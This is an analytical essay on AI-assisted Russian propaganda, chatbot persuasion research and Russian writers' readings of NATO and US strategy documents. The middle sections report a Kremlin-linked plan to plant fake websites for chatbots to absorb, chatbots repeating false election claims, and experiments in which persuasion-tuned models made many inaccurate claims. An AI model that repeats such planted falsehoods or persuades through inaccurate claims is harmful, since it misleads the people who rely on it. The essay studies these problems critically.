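A 300-word post takes about 400 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At ten dollars per million tokens, a million different posts would cost $4,000. The 2015 theory does not cover writing the posts, although AI has made the clearest difference at this step.

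In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured that difference at DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia. In September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's software to rewrite articles from other outlets. Its output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the articles from the AI period about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

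Operators sometimes copy existing articles, which takes even less work than generating them with AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Daniella Ginzburg (2026), in ynet's *OpenAI חשפה* ("OpenAI Revealed"), reports that the institute was fictitious, that its site carried articles copied from elsewhere, and that it claimed ties to well-known thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Famous names like these lend the copied articles authority.

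Cheap AI tools also let people produce propaganda without government backing. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes AI-made and AI-altered videos that show Russian forces in control of places they have not taken. Despite the title, the institute's analysts think the videos are a grassroots effort by several Russian military bloggers.

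### Spreading it through accounts, platforms and chatbots

The number of posts or accounts in a network is a poor guide to its audience, because new fake accounts have few followers and platforms delete many of them. Russia's networks are still growing, and Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) of Google's threat intelligence group write in *The Bear Necessities* that a system mobilised for the war in Ukraine has become a global asset again.

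Pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that the clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. Even if each view came from a different Ukrainian, the clips would have reached fewer than one in 200 people in the country, though the site treats this as a sizeable audience. The real share was probably much lower, since one person can watch several times and pro-Kremlin channels also attract Russians and others who already favour a Ukrainian surrender.

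The site adds that a deepfake can do harm without fooling everyone, because viewers may later doubt genuine statements by the same politicians. This is plausible, but view counts cannot confirm it.

Chatbots can also spread propaganda. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims. Brandt, who used to head the US intelligence office on foreign influence, argues that a chatbot can make a false story more credible than any social media post could.

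A chatbot can pick up false claims from its training data or from web pages it finds while answering a question. The Talarico video was only days old, so web search is the much more likely source in that case. Russian operators seem to be trying both routes. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes a plan by the Social Design Agency, a company with links to the Kremlin, to build thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia for search engines and chatbots to pick up. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the details.

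Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from Pravda, a Russian network of websites, and they repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found that chatbots repeated such falsehoods in only about 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was already spreading. Chatbots may be especially prone to repeating a new accusation against a candidate, because reliable sources will not yet have written much about it.

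### Changing minds

Investigators usually measure how far an operation spread, because they can observe that. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), for example, ranks operations from one, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to six, for operations that lead to a change of policy or a call for violence. View counts and rankings like these are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

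In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot moved people's views by 9.4 points on average across the conditions. The most persuasive combination moved them by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for a conversation that took about nine minutes. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, about 40% of the effect remained.

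Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the best instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. One training method had the model draft several replies and send the one that a second program rated most persuasive. With this method, a small model that anyone can download matched or beat a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need a secret data centre or a file on every citizen.

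The instructions that worked best had the model fill its case with facts and evidence. The models that made the most claims were the most persuasive, but they were also less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. This fits information warfare better than behavioural warfare, because the chatbots worked by giving people reasons, true or false, rather than by triggering a habit.

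The conditions were unusually favourable, though, since the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot. If one in a hundred of the 130,000 views of the Ukrainian deepfakes had led to a conversation like those in the experiment, 1,300 people's views would have shifted by about nine points at first and by about four a month later. The title of a December 2025 paper makes the same point: *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More than Persuasiveness*.

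Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

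The best measurement of a Russian campaign outside the laboratory predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to their survey answers from 2016. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Large numbers of AI-written posts would have the same problem if they mainly reached people who already agreed.

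The technology has improved since these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beats skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that AI can also influence what people do. That is closer to what Larina and Ovchinsky fear, though persuading someone to act is different from triggering a habit without their noticing.

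## How NATO and American sources are used to present Russia as a target

Experiments can measure how well a chatbot persuades people, but they can't identify which government is trying to persuade whom. Larina and Ovchinsky use Western texts to argue that the United States has chosen Russia as its target. Their quotations are often close to the originals, but their conclusions tend to go much further than the texts do.

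### How a NATO meeting became a plan to strike Russia

Ovchinsky's solo column of 14 November 2026, "NATO Is Preparing to Strike Russia", clearly shows how he uses NATO and American sources to present Russia as a target. The column is about missiles, so it is not evidence about cognitive warfare.

Ovchinsky starts with an official-sounding account of a meeting in Brussels on 10 November, where NATO, its member states and arms companies discussed how to supply long-range precision weapons. He gives it at length in Russian, and the translation appears hasty, since it seems to turn "deep strike" drones into deep-water ones. The account does not mention Russia, but Ovchinsky then adds in bold, "The main target of long-range precision strikes is Russia." He says NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, stated this directly in an address to the defence industry.

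The next quotations are from Rutte, who spoke on 11 November aboard a British aircraft carrier in Oslo. He asked companies to produce more and listed long-range strike systems alongside air defence, drones and intelligence. He accused Vladimir Putin of trying to divide NATO through arson, drone incidents and cyberattacks. He does not say in the quoted passages what the long-range systems would hit.

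Ovchinsky also writes that speakers at a Berlin security conference named Russia as NATO's chief enemy. But he quotes Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's military committee, as saying that threats come from several centres of power at once. Ovchinsky's closest support for his claim is the title of a panel on deterring Russian interference.

Ovchinsky's guess about the missiles is still reasonable. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, which all its members adopted, calls Russia the most significant and direct threat to their security, and would have been a better source than Rutte's speech. The headline is harder to defend, because NATO can prepare to hit Russian targets in a war without planning to start one. Ovchinsky's own text says the weapons are for deterrence and defence.

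In his column of 4 September 2026, "The US Is Modelling a NATO War with Russia", Ovchinsky relies more on the headline and emphasis. He relays a *Washington Post* article by David Ignatius about a war game that members of Congress and former officials played on 31 August. In the game, Russia attacks Moldova in 2028 and one of its drones kills civilians in Romania, a NATO member. The players from Congress decide that the American public would not support a strong response. Ignatius also cites a consultancy that counted 63 Russia-linked incidents in Europe since March, 43 of them involving drones or other airspace intrusions.

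The headline suggests an American plan, but most of the article describes Russian attacks and American passivity. Ovchinsky leaves these accusations in and does not dispute them. He italicizes Ignatius's call for a ceasefire and his proposals, including one for secret American and European help with strikes on Russia if Putin keeps attacking Ukrainian cities.

### The 2015 strategy in Russian and in English

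The joint article of 2015 treats a more important document, the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2015), in the same way. Larina and Ovchinsky introduce it as part of a plan for global dominance and "worldwide diktat". They then quote two fairly translated passages on America's economic strength and its duty to lead. In the same preface, President Obama wrote that the United States could not and should not "attempt to dictate the trajectory of all unfolding events". Larina and Ovchinsky should have addressed this sentence, although it does not refute their charge, since governments often describe themselves modestly.

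In their Russian translation of the third quotation, the United States has led international efforts "to punish Russia and counter its aggression". The English text has "to impose costs to counter Russian aggression". The translation turns one aim into two, so punishing Russia looks like a goal in itself. This rendering is harsh but not baseless, since the White House elsewhere promises to "exact an appropriate cost on transgressors", and military theorists commonly call such threats "deterrence by punishment".

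The claim that the strategy declares Russia the chief enemy is much further from the text. Larina and Ovchinsky cite the same sentence as proof, but it goes on to list the Islamic State, Ebola, nuclear materials and carbon emissions, so being on the list does not make Russia the chief enemy.

The gravest danger identified in the strategy is the possible use of nuclear weapons or materials by irresponsible states or terrorists. Its list of eight top strategic risks names no country. The White House also rejects building foreign policy "around a single threat or region" and offers Russia more cooperation if it changes course.

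American policy towards Russia had hardened, however. The Washington Examiner's *Obama targets Russia in new strategy* contrasted the new passages on sanctions and Ukraine with earlier language about a relationship based on "mutual interests". Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Moscow says new U.S. national security strategy 'anti-Russian'* (2015) reported that Putin's Security Council had called the strategy "anti-Russian". Larina and Ovchinsky therefore broadly agreed with the Russian government, and the Examiner's headline also described Russia as a target. But they also say that the West declared Russia its chief enemy before the active phase of the Ukrainian crisis. They cite nothing for this, and the earlier American language is evidence against it.

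Ovchinsky and Larina missed a passage that would have helped their case, in which the White House promised to impose costs on Russia "through sanctions and other means" and to counter "Moscow's deceptive propaganda with the unvarnished truth". The passage is open evidence of an information contest with Russia, but not of steering Russians through their habits.

### Five battlefields, seven spheres and a missing speech

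Larina and Ovchinsky say that American doctrine recognises five battlefields and seven spheres of confrontation, one of which is behavioural war. They attribute this to the Army's operating concept, other Pentagon documents and speeches by the defence secretary, Ashton Carter. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) does name five domains, or fields of operations, in *The U.S. Army Operating Concept* (2014): land, air, sea, space and cyberspace.

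The Army document also lists seven items, but these are functions within the Army: mission command, movement and manoeuvre, intelligence, fires, sustainment, engagement, and manoeuvre support and protection. Larina and Ovchinsky may have confused the two lists, or taken theirs from a speech they do not identify. The closest match is a remark that the Army must also act in "other contested spaces such as public perception, political subversion, and criminality".

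Another passage fits their theory better. TRADOC wants regular and special forces to work together to "understand, influence, or compel human behaviors and perceptions". But the passage describes soldiers who operate among a population and try to win over local leaders and institutions, much as American forces did in Afghanistan, rather than remote control of a country through data.

The Army had not settled on an enemy either. General David Perkins, who headed the command, wrote in the preface that "the enemy is unknown". Russia appears later as an example of a future threat, along with China, Iran, North Korea, the Islamic State and criminal networks. Larina and Ovchinsky also say that the new American approach leaves most conventional fighting to allies while the United States concentrates on nuclear and unconventional weapons. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Army document, in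 which the chief of staff argues that future conflicts "will ultimately be resolved on land".

Their account of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Initiative has a similar problem. They call it the "Third" initiative, probably confusing it with the "third offset strategy", a related Pentagon plan to regain a technological lead, and say its main task was to develop tools for new kinds of war. Chuck Hagel, Carter's predecessor, explained it in Defense One (2014) as a response to countries "like Russia and China" that were modernising their forces to blunt America's advantage. He compared it with two Cold War programmes for offsetting Soviet strength. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) lists technologies including big data, robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation and 3D printing, but no behavioural weapon.

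The most important American source in the article is a speech in which Carter supposedly called for a weapon nobody could copy, but Larina and Ovchinsky give neither its title nor its date. The only footnote in their paragraph cites Marc Goodman's *Future Crimes*, a book about technology and crime. It came out in February 2015, the month Carter took office, so it cannot contain a speech he gave to technology executives later that year. Carter did lecture at Stanford in April 2015, but he used the lecture to announce a new cyber strategy and a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley.

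### What NATO's researchers have written

None of the eleven references in the 2015 article is a NATO document. NATO's work on cognitive warfare began about five years later, so Larina and Ovchinsky could not have used it. Ovchinsky's November column on NATO does not mention this work, which would give a Russian critic better material than most of what he and Larina cite.

The most quotable text is du Cluzel (2021), written for the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's forces for the future. Du Cluzel argues that trust is the main target of cognitive warfare. He wants NATO to recognise a sixth domain, the "Human Domain", and writes that "developing capabilities to harm the cognitive abilities of opponents will be a necessity".

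Part of the study resembles the theory of behavioural warfare. Du Cluzel calls knowledge of behaviour a strategic asset and suggests that armed forces could use behavioural economics systematically to understand how adversaries decide. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. He says the data gave the company insight into people's minds and that others could turn such knowledge into offensive and defensive capabilities.

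The example is weaker than he suggests. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported in 2020 that it had mainly used common methods and that its own staff had doubts about their accuracy. Du Cluzel's study even includes a warning from a 1997 text on "social engineering", the art of getting people to comply, that the method is not mind control and cannot make people act "wildly outside of their normal behaviour".

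The study was not NATO policy either. Allied Command Transformation sponsored it, but a disclaimer says it reflects discussions on the hub's forums and cannot be quoted as an official statement of the command or NATO's members. NATO did not adopt the study's main recommendation. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report published by NATO's Chief Scientist in December 2025, notes that cognition is still not a separate domain.

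NATO's research organisation began more systematic work on cognitive warfare with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-356. The team's technical report proposed a plan for research on how to defend against it and reduce its effects. The report organised the subject in a "House Model" with seven areas of knowledge, from neuroscience to the study of society and culture. Korobeynikov and colleagues object that this model maps the relevant disciplines but does not explain how an attack spreads through a society.

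By late 2025 the programme had grown to 20 research activities with more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. The Chief Scientist's report says these studies take a "purely defensive posture". But in the foreword, the Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, writes of investing in the ability "to defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare", and of learning to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". A Russian reader can fairly take this as interest in attack. The report is not official policy either, but it carries more weight than du Cluzel's study because it comes from the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leaders.

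The 2026 paper by Korobeynikov and two colleagues, all Ukrainian, focuses on defence. They argue that a society depends on stable structures, such as shared tests of truth, common values, a sense of identity, trust and expectations about the future, and that an attack on one can weaken the others. For example, people who stop trusting the sources they use to check facts may also lose faith in elections and then in their fellow citizens. They want governments to find the most connected weak points and strengthen them in advance. The cyber defence centre in Tallinn that published the paper is accredited by NATO but outside its command structure, and the paper does not necessarily reflect the views of the centre or NATO.

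NATO's adopted policies are less dramatic, but they do include offensive influence. Its doctrine provides for psychological operations, which NATO describes as planned communication with approved audiences to influence their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. Its 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept makes "cognitive superiority" a long-term aim. Allied Command Transformation's working definition of cognitive warfare covers both disrupting and protecting the thinking of individuals and groups. These documents show that NATO wants to be able to influence opponents, but not that it has a programme for directing Russia's population.

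### Who is attacking whom

By contrast, the Western analysts Bugayova and Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War call Russia a key player in cognitive warfare. They argue that the Kremlin uses it to make opponents accept Russia's premises and lose the will to act. Its tools, they say, include propaganda, military exercises, sabotage and exaggerated claims of battlefield success.

Ofer Fridman (2018) traced an earlier dispute like this in *Russian "Hybrid Warfare"*. An American military writer, Frank Hoffman, had popularised the term "hybrid warfare" for enemies such as Hezbollah that mix regular and irregular fighting. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO officials applied it to Russia. Russian writers borrowed the term for what they saw as a Western strategy of breaking states from inside, and combined it with older Russian theories of subversion. Fridman argues that politics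 shaped the concept on both sides. In Russia, politicians and commentators could use it to present protests, sanctions and critical reporting as parts of a single foreign attack.

"Cognitive warfare" can be used the same way because its boundaries are vague. Korobeynikov and colleagues cite a critique of NATO's concept by Deppe and Schaal, who call the problem "conceptual stretching". If any message that changes attitudes counts as cognitive warfare, either side can find an attack almost anywhere. A 2025 assessment in *Small Wars Journal*, an American publication on irregular conflict, also found that the term has no agreed meaning.

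Korobeynikov and colleagues describe an older Soviet theory, "reflexive control", in which an attacker feeds an opponent selected information so that the opponent chooses what the attacker wants. The opponent feels free and does not notice that the attacker has already narrowed the options. Larina and Ovchinsky accuse the United States of building something close to this, but they never mention the Soviet precedent. Their accusation could still be true, but the idea need not have originated in the United States.

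Counts of exposed influence operations give some idea of which countries run them. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported in 2024 that it had removed 39 covert networks originating in Russia since 2017, more than from any other country. Iran came second with 30. The comparison is imperfect because Meta is an American company and may look harder for Russian networks than for American ones. But it has exposed at least one network from the United States.

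### A covert American operation in Russian

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described this operation in *Unheard Voice* (2022). Twitter and Meta had removed overlapping groups of accounts that promoted American interests under false identities, and had given the researchers data on them. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the probable countries of origin, while Meta named only the United States. Three months later, Meta linked the network to people associated with the US military.

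The accounts targeted the Middle East and Central Asia. Those aimed at Central Asia posted largely in Russian, praised American aid and criticised Russia, especially over its invasion of Ukraine. Some used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. The operators also ran a fake news outlet, Intergazeta, which copied material from real Russian-language media such as Meduza and the BBC's Russian service.

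Few people paid attention to these accounts. The Twitter data contained almost 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts over ten years, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the data were open about their connection to the US military.

In 2024 Reuters reported a secret campaign that the exposure had not revealed, in which the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese Covid-19 vaccines, first in the Philippines and later in Central Asia and the Middle East. A senior defence official confirmed that the campaign had taken place.

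These cases are much better evidence for Larina and Ovchinsky's suspicions than the passages they quote from the National Security Strategy. They show the American military deceiving foreign audiences, including Russian speakers, and endangering people's health in the vaccine campaign. But the operators used false identities, slanted stories and rumours, which are ordinary tools of information warfare. Neither investigation found them using big data to trigger habits, and their posts got few retweets in the campaign Graphika and Stanford measured.
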